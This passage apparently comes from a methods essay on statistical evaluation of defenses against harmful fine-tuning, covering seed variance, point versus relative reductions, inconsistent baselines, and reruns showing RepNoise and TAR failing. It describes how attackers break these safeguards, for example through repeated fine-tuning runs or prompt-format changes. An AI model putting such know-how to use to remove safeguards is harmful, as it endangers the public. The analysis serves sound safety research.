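The usual test of a defense also includes safety training, which Fraser and colleagues did not repeat. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated both safety training and pretraining, the stage before it, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They started with 75 public models of 1 billion weights, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 text collections. They safety-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Jailbreak prompts wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past refusals. Every model answered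 3,212 of these prompts, 20 times each.

In the researchers' experiments, repeating safety training barely changed which prompts the models failed to refuse, but repeating pretraining changed this a lot. When two models differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, their non-refusal rates on each prompt had a correlation of 0.984, after a correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same text, and to 0.779 when the text differed too.

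How often a model breaks is a separate measure, and it is more relevant to a harmful score. Differences between text collections accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, differences between pretraining runs for 32%, and the order of safety-training examples for 19%. One model's rate typically differed by 3.44 points from the average for its text collection. Combining these figures gives a standard deviation of about 2 points for the order of the examples alone. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, their conclusion about which collection produced safer models contradicted the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

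Tests of defenses usually start the defended and undefended copies from the same pretrained model, so differences between pretraining runs do not distort the comparison. But a result on Llama-2-7B alone comes from one pretraining run, and another run on the same text might give a different result.

Publishing the seed does not fully solve this problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice with the original seed. After safety training, models from the original and repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation can grow over a long training run.

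### A 7.7-point range in task accuracy

The accuracy of a fine-tuned model can also vary between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times and changed only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. Average accuracy across mathematics, commonsense and logic questions was 76.2% in the first run, 68.7% in the second and 76.4% in the third. The questions were the same each time and the model always chose the most probable next word fragment, so nearly all of the 7.7-point range must come from training.

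The range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured with single runs. They report that the experiment overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Other measures varied much less. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. A stable result on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee a stable result on another, and their accuracy figures do not show how much a harmful score would vary.

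The four studies give these rough standard deviations:

| Study | What changed between repeats | What the study measured | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Sampled answers | Safety labels on 876 prompts | At most about 0.9 points |
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed and sampled answers | Harmful requests fulfilled, out of 440 | About 4 points in the least stable case |
| Chang and colleagues | Order of safety-training examples | Non-refusals on jailbreak prompts | About 2 points |
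| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining run and order of safety-training examples | Non-refusals on jailbreak prompts | 3.4 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on Greek questions | 4.4 points |

The figure for Fraser and colleagues is the 9-point range divided by 2.33, the average range of five values measured in standard deviations. None of the four studies retrained a defense, though other researchers have retrained RepNoise and TAR with five seeds. For a defense whose variation nobody has measured, 4 points is a cautious guess.

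### Repeats hidden inside a paper

A paper that reports only single runs may still contain repeats, because its default configuration often appears in several tables. A reader can look for repeats by finding every result that uses the default settings. Identical numbers usually mean that the researchers copied one result. In the Booster paper, for example, Huang and colleagues give a harmful score of 8.30% and a fine-tune accuracy of 93.23% for the default configuration in five tables, almost certainly from a single run.

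The conflicting score of 4.0%, from the table on the number of harmful examples, comes with a fine-tune accuracy of 93.46%, so it is a separate result. The stated defaults are the same, but the table does not restate λ, the weight of Booster's added term. Changing λ can greatly affect the harmful score, which was 5.2% with λ at 20 and 23.4% with λ at 50. An unmentioned change in λ could explain the difference just as well as a different seed could.

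The neighboring runs, with 50, 100, 500 and 5,000 harmful examples, had harmful scores of 5.1%, 2.3%, 5.0% and 4.0%. The scores show no trend with the number of examples, so these runs are close to being four repeats, with an average of 4.1% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The 8.3% is more than three standard deviations above that average. If all five results came from the same configuration, one that far from the other four would occur about one time in 16. This makes a difference in settings somewhat more likely but does not rule out chance.

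Training with a defense switched off repeats the baseline. Huang and colleagues tried several sizes for the harmful step that Booster simulates, including zero. At zero, the weights are the same before and after the step, so the term Booster adds vanishes and the method becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The harmful score was 31.8% in that case, compared with 33.7% for the SFT baseline. This 1.9-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the 1.6 points by which RepNoise beat the baseline on the same task.

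An apparent difference between training runs can come from a mislabeled setting. The Booster paper's comparison of four fine-tuning tasks gives the SFT baseline a harmful score of 14.8% on GSM8K, supposedly at the default harmful ratio of 10%. A later table gives 23.2% for the same task and ratio, which is 8.4 points higher. However, the later table also gives 14.8% at a ratio of 5%, with exactly the same fine-tune accuracy as the first table, and the RepNoise figures match in the same way. The first table almost certainly shows results for 5% harmful data.

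In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues report harmful scores of 48.2%, 48.9% and 49.0% for what seems to be one configuration. The 49.0% comes from a table that varies the strength of Vaccine's perturbations, and it counts as a repeat only if the strength used there, 2, is the default. The 48.9% cannot come from one test on 500 prompts, which would give a multiple of 0.2, so it may be an average or a misprint. The other two scores differ by four prompts.

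The Vaccine paper also has an appendix table with 50.4% for Vaccine and 59.2% for the SFT baseline. These results should not count as repeats, because the model or the hardware was probably different. Each training step took about a third as long as in the paper's main timing results for Llama-2-7B.

| Configuration | First result | Second result | Gap | Do the settings match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
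| Booster, default | 8.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 | As far as stated, but λ may differ |
| SFT baseline and Booster with a step size of zero | 33.7% | 31.8% | 1.9 | Yes, mathematically the same method |
| Vaccine, default | 48.2% | 49.0% | 0.8 | Only if the default strength is 2 |
| Vaccine paper's SFT baseline, 5% harmful data | 52.6% | 52.8% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Vaccine paper's model without safety training, 5% harmful data | 81.0% | 82.4% | 1.4 | Yes |

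Even a true match may not mean the model was trained twice. In each of the last two rows, the fine-tune accuracy is identical both times, so the researchers may have tested one trained model twice. The gap would then reflect only differences in the sampled answers. Hidden repeats can raise or ease doubts about a result, but they can't replace runs that the researchers planned and described.

### What two or three runs cannot establish

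Two or three runs give a very poor estimate of how much a method varies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points for their three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The estimate is even less precise with two runs. If the two Booster results really are repeats, their standard deviation is 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 97, which rules out almost nothing except perfect stability. The small gap between the two Vaccine results is equally weak evidence that Vaccine is stable, because two runs of a highly variable method will sometimes give similar results.

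With only a few runs, researchers also can't tell whether scores vary steadily or training occasionally fails. Two of the three Greek models scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. Scores may spread evenly around 74%, or most runs may reach 76% while a few go wrong. Occasional failure would matter greatly for a defense, since a developer releases one trained model, not an average of several. Three successful runs do little to rule it out. A method that failed in 63% of runs would still succeed three times in a row one time in 20, and a method that failed in 45% of runs would succeed five times in a row just as often.

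### The interval for a difference between two methods

The usual way to compare two methods with a few runs each is a t-interval. It resembles the 95% interval for a difference between two scores, except that each run now counts as one observation, however many prompts it includes. With k runs per method, the interval is

(difference between the two averages) ± t × s × √(2/k)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs of the same method, pooled over both methods. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96. It is larger because s is estimated from a few runs and may be too low, and it shrinks toward 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

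| Runs per method | t | Margin if s is 2 points | Margin if s is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | ±8.6 | ±17.2 |
| 3 | 2.78 | ±4.5 | ±9.1 |
| 5 | 2.31 | ±2.9 | ±5.8 |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±1.9 | ±3.8 |

Suppose three runs of a baseline give harmful scores of 30%, 34% and 38%, and three runs of a defense give 22%, 26% and 30%. The averages are 34% and 26%, and both standard deviations are 4 points. The defense looks better by 8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1 to 17, so the difference is not significant. With five runs each and the same averages and standard deviations, the interval would run from 2 to 14. The difference would then be significant, but its size would still be quite uncertain.

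Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 runs per method for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either number of runs.

The t-interval assumes that the runs are independent, that both methods vary by similar amounts, and that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The second assumption is doubtful when a defense works well, because scores near zero have less room to vary. Welch's version of the interval avoids this assumption by estimating the two standard deviations separately. An occasional failure would break the third assumption, and three runs are too few to check for that reliably.

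With one run per method, s can't be estimated and no t-interval can be calculated, so a reader has to take a value for s from elsewhere. If the standard deviation is 4 points, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 11 points about one time in 20. Booster's 25.4-point advantage on SST2 is far above that limit, but Vaccine's 9.8-point advantage falls within it, even though it was significant when only the choice of prompts counted as chance. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the limit drops to 2.8 points and run-to-run variation can't explain Vaccine's result. The strength of the evidence for Vaccine therefore depends on the standard deviation between runs, which its main tables do not report.

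A complete run of an alignment-stage defense includes the safety training. If researchers save time by safety-training one model and then fine-tuning it five times with different seeds, the five results don't capture how much the safety training varies between runs, so a confidence interval computed from them would be too narrow for a claim about the method.

At the training speeds Huang and colleagues report, five complete runs each of Booster and the SFT baseline would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor, plus testing time.

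## Percentage points, relative reductions and shifting baselines

A claim that a defense reduces the harmful score by some percentage can refer to percentage points (the difference between the two scores) or to a relative reduction (that difference divided by the starting score). In the papers discussed here, it nearly always refers to percentage points, though most of the papers don't name the unit.

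In the introduction to the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues write that Booster lowers average harmful scores by "up-to 17.26%" compared with Vaccine. The averages are 28.20% for Vaccine and 10.94% for Booster, so 17.26 is the difference in percentage points. A reader who took it for a relative reduction would think Booster gave about a sixth fewer unsafe answers than Vaccine, when it gave 61% fewer (17.26 / 28.20).

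Because a baseline score is below 100%, the relative reduction is always larger than the number of points. Readers who mistake points for a relative reduction will therefore underestimate both a defense's benefit and its side effects. According to the same paper, Vaccine lowers Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on math problems by 4.3%, measured before any user's fine-tuning. Accuracy was 13.8% with ordinary safety training and 9.5% with Vaccine, a relative loss of nearly a third.

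Percentage points and relative reductions are both valid measures. The reduction in points is the number of unsafe answers a defense prevents per 100 harmful prompts, and the relative reduction is the share of the baseline's unsafe answers that it prevents. The relative figure also depends on whether one counts unsafe or safe answers, while the size of the change in points is the same for both. When Booster lowers the harmful score by 25.4 points, from 33.7% to 8.3%, unsafe answers fall by 75%, but safe answers rise by only 38%, from 66.3% to 91.7%.

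### How the two measures rank the same results

Huang and colleagues report reductions of 25.4%, 23.6%, 8.4% and 4.0% on four fine-tuning tasks, all in points:

| Fine-tuning task | SFT baseline | Booster | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.7% | 8.3% | 25.4 | 75% |
| AGNEWS | 30.7% | 7.1% | 23.6 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 14.8% | 6.4% | 8.4 | 57% |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7% | 36.7% | 4.0 | 10% |

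In points, Booster's reduction on GSM8K is only a third of its reduction on SST2. The GSM8K baseline gave 148 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, so a perfect defense could have gained only 14.8 points. That baseline is probably mislabeled and comes from a harmful ratio of 5%. At 10%, Booster lowers the score from 23.2% to 9.5%, a reduction of 13.7 points or 59%. This is a much larger reduction in points than with the first baseline, but the relative reduction is almost the same. On AlpacaEval, Booster does poorly by either measure.

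The two measures can also rank results in exactly opposite orders, as they do when the harmful ratio varies on SST2:

| Harmful ratio | SFT baseline | Booster | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% | 17.1 | 78% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% | 25.4 | 75% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 14.2% | 35.1 | 71% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% | 36.2 | 59% |

As the user's data become more harmful, Booster's improvement over the baseline grows in percentage points but shrinks as a relative reduction. This happens because the baseline gives more unsafe answers, and Booster prevents more of them but a smaller share. The relative reduction is a better measure than the point difference of whether Booster withstands heavier attacks, and Booster's own score, which rises from 4.8% to 25.5%, is better than either.

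*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal. The method takes the change that safety training made to a model's weights, finds the few directions that matter most for safety, and moves the weights further along them without more training. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on five datasets and measured the attack success rate, which corresponds to the harmful score. On GSM8K, LoX lowered the rate from 11% to 0%, the smallest of the five reductions in percentage points but the largest in relative terms. On one of the two malicious datasets, it lowered the rate from 84.3% to 42.3%, a drop of 42 points but the smallest relative reduction of the five.

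Relative changes are unstable when the baseline rate is near zero. With no harmful examples in the user's data, the SFT baseline gave 13 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts and Booster gave 19, a rise of 0.6 percentage points, or 46%. The 95% interval for the relative change, which accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, runs from a fall of 27% to a rise of 194%, so the 46% is too uncertain to mean much.

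A single such value can distort an average. Vaccine also gave 13 unsafe answers under these conditions. Booster's relative reduction compared with Vaccine is 61% if one averages the scores over the five harmful ratios before dividing, but 41% if one calculates a relative reduction at each ratio and averages those. The second figure is lower because the test with clean data counts as −46%. Without that test, it would be 63%.

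### What "up to" and "on average" hide

Two more defenses act after the user's fine-tuning. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, delete the weights that contribute most to harmful text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, add an adjustment to the weights that raises the model's error on harmful answers. The headline claims for these and three other defenses come from the papers' abstracts or introductions:

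| Defense | Claim | Harmful scores | Points | Relative reduction | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Huang and colleagues | "up-to 9.8%" | 52.6% to 42.8% | 9.8 | 19% | Largest gap at any of five harmful ratios |
| Antidote, Huang and colleagues | "up-to 17.8%" | 79.0% to 61.2% | 17.8 | 23% | Largest gap at any of five harmful ratios |
| Booster, Huang and colleagues | "up-to 17.26%" | 28.2% to 10.9% | 17.3 | 61% | Average over five harmful ratios, compared with Vaccine |
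| Panacea, Wang and colleagues | "up-to 21.5%" | 45.2% to 23.7% | 21.5 | 48% | Average over six harmful ratios |
| LoX, Perin and colleagues | "11% to 54% absolute reductions" | 11% to 0%; 63% to 9% | 11; 54 | 100%; 86% | Smallest and largest gaps on five datasets |

All five claims are in percentage points, but only Perin and colleagues make this clear, by using the word "absolute". The reductions claimed for Antidote and Booster are almost equal in points, but Antidote prevented less than a quarter of the unsafe answers in its best case, while Booster prevented three fifths on average. Booster's reduction was also measured against another defense instead of an undefended model.

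In these papers, "up to" often introduces the maximum of one table, and the figure is neither the best result in the paper nor a typical one. Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval, more than the advertised 9.8. Antidote's largest gap is 21.5 points, on Gemma-7B. Booster's average advantage over Vaccine is 22.0 points in a table that varies the amount of user data and 23.0 in one that varies the model.

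The "up to" figure in the Panacea paper's abstract is the method's advantage over the SFT baseline, which has no defense. Wang and colleagues compare Panacea's average with those of four alternatives, and its advantage is 10.4 points over Vaccine, 12.3 over RepNoise, 21.4 over Booster and 21.5 over SFT. The margin over Vaccine, the closest competitor, is about half the figure in the abstract.

An average depends on which conditions the researchers included. Booster's advantage over Vaccine at the five harmful ratios, from 0% to 20%, is −0.6, 7.3, 20.0, 29.9 and 29.7 points. The average is 17.26 points, but leaving out the test with clean data would raise it to 21.7. The average gives each ratio equal weight, but a real fine-tuning service presumably receives far more clean uploads than uploads with 20% harmful examples.

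Sometimes a percentage in the text matches the tables neither as percentage points nor as a relative reduction. The Booster paper reports reductions of 19.68% and 16.7% compared with RepNoise and Vaccine across the four tasks, but the scores in its table give 13.5 and 10.5 points, or relative reductions of 48% and 42%. The Antidote paper reports an average reduction of 11.56% over five harmful ratios, but its table gives 12.64 points, or a relative reduction of 17%. These mismatches may be left over from earlier drafts, but the raw scores are the safer source whatever the cause.

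Hossain and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid these problems by giving both scores. For example, they write that Booster lowered a StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.41 against a weakened attack. They also say what their percentages are relative to, as when they disregard attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value. For a model that starts at 45%, the limit is a loss of 4.5 percentage points.

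### Why baselines differ between papers

A reduction also depends on the baseline, and the baseline varies greatly from paper to paper. The following results are all for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on SST2:

| Paper | SFT baseline, no harmful data | SFT baseline, 10% harmful | Vaccine, 10% harmful | Vaccine's reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Huang and colleagues | 48.6% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 7.0 | 13% |
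| Booster, Huang and colleagues | 1.3% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 5.4 | 16% |
| Panacea, Wang and colleagues | Not given for SST2 | 55.5% | 53.8% | 1.7 | 3% |
| Antidote, Huang and colleagues | 52.3% | 79.0% | 80.0% | −1.0 | −1% |

With no harmful data, the baseline is 1.3% in the Booster paper and 48.6% in the Vaccine paper. The user's fine-tuning was nearly the same in both: 1,000 examples, 20 passes and the same learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights). The safety training differed much more:

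| Safety training | Vaccine paper | Booster paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Source of safe answers | BeaverTails | A version of BeaverTails enriched for RepNoise |
| Passes through the data | 50 | 20 |
| Examples per training step | 5 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Adapter rank (a measure of its size) | 8 | 32 |

The source of the safe answers is the most likely explanation. The Antidote paper, like the Vaccine paper, takes them directly from BeaverTails, and its baseline with no harmful data is 52.3%. Wang and colleagues use the RepNoise version, as the Booster paper does, and their baseline with no harmful data is 5.2%, measured on GSM8K. The number of examples can't be the main reason, because the Antidote paper also uses 5,000. This is an inference from four papers that also differ in other ways. A direct test would change only the source of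 the safe answers.

Other results also suggest that the high baselines come from weak safety training. The Vaccine paper reports a harmful score of 43.8% for what appears to be the Vaccine model before any user fine-tuning. In the Antidote paper, the SFT baseline scored 52.8% even when the learning rate was so low that the model learned almost nothing from the user's data. These models gave unsafe answers to about half the prompts before any attack.

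With 10% harmful data, Vaccine's score was 7.0 points lower than the baseline's, but it was already 6.2 points lower with no harmful data. The harmful examples raised the baseline's score by 6.6 points and Vaccine's by 5.8, and this 0.8-point difference is far smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. So at this ratio, the Vaccine paper offers some evidence that the method makes a model safer from the start, but almost none that it limits the damage from harmful data. In the Booster paper, by contrast, the harmful examples raised the baseline's score by 32.4 points and Booster's by only 6.4.

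The user's fine-tuning explains other differences. The Panacea paper closely follows the Booster paper's safety training but uses a higher learning rate for the user's fine-tuning. The SFT baseline on SST2 rises from 33.7% to 55.5%, and Booster's advantage shrinks from 25.4 to 6.0 points, or from 75% to 11% in relative terms. The Antidote paper uses an even higher learning rate and five times as much user data, and Vaccine has no advantage there. Huang and colleagues argue in that paper that existing defenses, including Vaccine and RepNoise, fail when the user's fine-tuning is more intensive.

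Tiansheng Huang is an author of all four papers, so unfamiliarity with Vaccine or Booster is unlikely to explain their weaker results. Converting points to relative reductions does not make the papers comparable, because the defense works less well under some conditions. The order of two defenses can also change. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Booster scored slightly lower than Vaccine in the Booster paper (9.5% and 10.5%) but much higher in the Panacea paper (42.3% and 25.4%). To compare two defenses, a reader needs results from one experiment that treated both alike.

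### Different tests of safety

Papers also measure safety in different ways. Perin and colleagues take harmful prompts from AdvBench and have a GPT model judge the answers, while the four papers in the baseline comparison use the prompts and moderation model from BeaverTails. A 20-point drop on one test need not correspond to a 20-point drop on the other.

Hossain and colleagues measured how well four safety tests agree. They attacked six models in eight ways and recorded how much each attack changed each score. They calculated rank correlations between the tests across the 48 model-attack pairs, where 1 means identical rankings. StrongREJECT had a correlation of 0.71 with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Its correlation was 0.66 with SafetyGap, which tests whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and 0.54 with Policy-Eval, which grades answers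 against companies' usage policies.

If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.71 means that two tests rank a pair of attacks differently by damage about 24% of the time, and a correlation of 0.54 means they do so about 31% of the time. With only 48 results, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for JailbreakBench and 0.3 to 0.7 for Policy-Eval, so the data don't establish which test correlates more strongly with StrongREJECT. Agreement may be even weaker for defenses, because the 48 results include both mild and severe attacks, which are easy to tell apart, whereas defenses tested against the same attack often have similar scores.

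Whether a defense appears to help can depend on which of a benchmark's graders is used. StrongREJECT has two graders, a general language model given written instructions and a smaller model trained for the task. Averaged over malicious attacks, the general model gave a score of 0.85 to both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version defended with CRL. The trained grader gave 0.76 to the undefended model and 0.70 to the CRL version. CRL's relative reduction is therefore 0% with the general model and 8% with the trained grader.

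### A rule for reporting

A paper should give both raw scores, the difference in points with its 95% interval, and the relative reduction. Readers can use the raw scores to check the arithmetic and see how severe the attack was. Adding both scores after fine-tuning on clean data also helps, because readers can then see how much of the difference existed without an attack.

The relative reduction needs an interval as well, especially when the scores are low. If p₁ is the baseline's score and p₂ the defended model's, both as fractions and each from n prompts, the 95% interval for the ratio p₂/p₁ runs from

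(p₂/p₁) × e^(−1.96s) to (p₂/p₁) × e^(1.96s), where s = √( (1 − p₁)/(np₁) + (1 − p₂)/(np₂) )

Subtracting both ends of the ratio's interval from 1 gives the interval for the relative reduction. The formula doesn't work if either score is zero. Like the interval for the percentage-point difference, this interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so researchers who have several runs should calculate both intervals from the differences between runs.

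| Result on SST2 | Harmful scores | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, 5% harmful data | 52.6% to 42.8% | 9.8 (3.6 to 16.0) | 19% (7% to 29%) |
| Booster, 10% harmful data | 33.7% to 8.3% | 25.4 (22.0 to 28.8) | 75% (69% to 80%) |

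## Rerunning the original tests of RepNoise and TAR

Correctly reported scores can still mislead readers if they came from a lucky run. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024, by repeating the original tests of RepNoise and TAR five times each. Their study is the clearest attempt to replicate results on defenses against harmful fine-tuning. Both defenses held in some runs and failed in others, although little more than the random seed had changed.

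Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because the original papers clearly define which attacks each defense should withstand and what counts as a failure.

### What the original papers claimed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, applied RepNoise to Meta's safety-trained chat version of Llama-2-7B. They then played the part of an attacker who has the weights, and fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. They used two amounts of data and three learning rates. A classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and they averaged the scores:

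| Attacker's data | Learning rate | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | Lowest | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 examples | Middle | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 examples | Highest | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 examples | Lowest | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 examples | Middle | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 examples | Highest | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Both models scored 0.05 before the attacks. Rosati and colleagues concluded that RepNoise was the only defense in their comparison that consistently and significantly resisted all the attacks (p < 0.001). They also wrote that an attacker who searched thoroughly for good training settings could still succeed, so RepNoise was not yet a comprehensive defense.

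Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used TAR mainly to prevent fine-tuning from restoring a model's hazardous knowledge. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and then applied TAR. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

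In the current version of the TAR paper, the original model answers 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's accuracy averages 35.2%, while the best of four other methods ends up at 61.3%. According to Qi and colleagues, the first version made the broader claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and it reported tests against 28 attacks.

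### Five runs of each attack

Qi and colleagues used the models and code that the original researchers had released, with the same attack settings, data and scoring. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The original code always presented the examples in the same order and always chose the model's most probable next word fragment, so it contained no randomness and rerunning it would have produced the same scores.

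TAR's code included shuffling, but because of a fault, the training library could switch it off or replace the researchers' seed with its own default. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data before passing it to the library.

| Test | Published result | Worst of five reruns | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, middle and highest learning rates | 0.10 to 0.13 | Almost the same as the undefended model | 0.72 to 0.74 in the original paper |
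| TAR, two of three attacks | Close to 25% | Above 60% | About 71% |
| TAR, third attack | About 45% | Above 60% | About 71% |

The published numbers for both defenses fell within the range of the reruns. Qi and colleagues also replicated the published RepNoise scores when they turned shuffling off again.

The choice of test questions can't explain TAR's failures. Accuracy rose by about 35 points, from 25% to about 60%. WMDP has 1,273 biosecurity questions, so the standard error at 60% accuracy is only 1.4 points.

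The reruns repeated only the attack, using the same defended models each time, so they test the released models rather than RepNoise and TAR as methods. This is the right test for a released model, because every attacker starts from the same weights.

### Reproducing a number and supporting a claim

Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers, but their results contradict the claims that the original researchers based on them. A claim that a defense resists an attack has to hold when other people carry out that attack, whatever order their data is in, and not only in the particular run that produced the published score.

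The RepNoise paper reports a p-value below 0.001 from a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to rank above another. Because the code had no randomness, the test could not measure variation between runs of the same attack. The p-value is evidence against one kind of chance result, but the defense could still fail if the training data were in a different order.

A fixed order can also make a defense look better than it is. If researchers tune a defense against an attack that always uses the same order, the result may withstand that order and few others. Rosati and colleagues say that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings, so this could have happened to them, although the reruns don't prove it.

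Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, because of the seed fault, every data order in their original tests of TAR had also appeared in the attacks they simulated while training the defense. The tests therefore could not show how TAR would perform against a data order not used in training.

The reruns also cast doubt on Rosati and colleagues' explanation that RepNoise works by removing information about harmful tasks from the model's internal representations. If the information were gone, training on harmless data could not restore it. But when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, it regained much of its ability to answer harmful questions. This result also conflicts with Rosati and colleagues' report that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this kind.

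### Training software and question format

Qi and colleagues next repeated the attacks with a widely used training program instead of the original researchers' code. With this program, the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently. The attacks on TAR also became more reliable.

They attribute the difference to the training program, but the new code also changed two other things. It corrected a fault in the original RepNoise attack that had made the model learn to predict meaningless filler as well as answers, and it sampled the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most probable word fragment. Random sampling is unlikely to explain a complete failure of the defense, since its effects mostly cancel out over many prompts. Correcting the fault may well have contributed, in which case the original test was weaker than its designers intended.

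About 75% of the RepNoise test items also appeared in the data used to train the defense and carry out the attack. Qi and colleagues therefore collected 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions from the BeaverTails collections, with no overlap. They again found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one. This strengthens their case because RepNoise's developers had claimed protection against new examples from the same source.

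Even without any fine-tuning, the first released TAR model's accuracy on WMDP depended on the question format. It scored at chance in the standard format, but above 45% when it received the same questions in Llama-3's usual conversation format and people or GPT-4o graded its full answers. The model had therefore kept much more hazardous knowledge than the standard test detected.

Even a small change to the prompt could have a large effect. Adding a marker for the start of the text raised the same model's accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%, while the undefended model's rose only from 71.1% to 73.2%. The 15.8-point increase is nearly nine standard errors, so the choice of questions does not explain it.

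### Why a security claim depends on the worst run

Qi and colleagues distinguish two claims that a developer might make. An average-case claim is about ordinary users, who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, while a worst-case claim is about an adversary who is trying to remove them. The RepNoise and TAR papers both address the worst case.

An average-case claim is about the typical result. If 1,000 customers each fine-tune a model once and the defense fails in 2% of runs, about 20 of them will get an unsafe model. Reducing that percentage is useful even if it never reaches zero.

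An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model many times, test each copy and keep the most harmful one. The other copies don't matter. If one run breaks the defense with probability q, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of k runs breaks it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Chance that one run breaks the defense | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
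| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A defense that holds in 95% of runs therefore fails against most attackers who try 20 times. Repeating an attack on a model of this size doesn't take much hardware. Qi and colleagues used a single graphics processor for each attack in their main RepNoise reruns. The formula may understate the danger, because it assumes that the attacker repeats the same attack without learning from the failures.

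An average can hide successful attacks. TAR's average accuracy of 35.2% after 26 attacks could mean that every attack raised accuracy by about 7 points, or that 21 attacks left it at 28.1% and five raised it to 65%. In the first case, the model would have resisted every attack fairly well, but in the second, an attacker could have recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

The detailed results for TAR look more like the second case. Accuracy stayed near chance after nearly all the attacks, but TAR was less robust to a few. Qi and colleagues point out that one type of fine-tuning largely broke TAR but accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the original average. Most of the others were variations on a single attack, so they added less evidence than the same number of distinct attacks would have. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds when making a security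 claim.

A defense doesn't have to withstand every conceivable attack. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defense could similarly be rated for a stated kind of fine-tuning and a stated amount of computing, but the claim should still cover the worst run within those limits.

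### How many successful runs are enough

Suppose a defense survives every run of an attack. The chance of this is (1 − q)^k, where q is again the probability that a single run breaks it. If q is large, a long series without a failure is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which such a series would happen only 5% of the time:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
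|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on the defense's failure rate below 5%. If the defense failed 5% of the time, an attacker would still need only 20 attempts on average to break it. For larger numbers of runs, k, the limit is about 3/k.

Pooling different attacks doesn't remove this requirement. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each of their 26 biosecurity attacks with three seeds, for 78 runs in total. If these had all been repeats of one attack and none had succeeded, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 4%. But an attacker can choose the most effective of the 26, and three runs give little information about how often that attack works.

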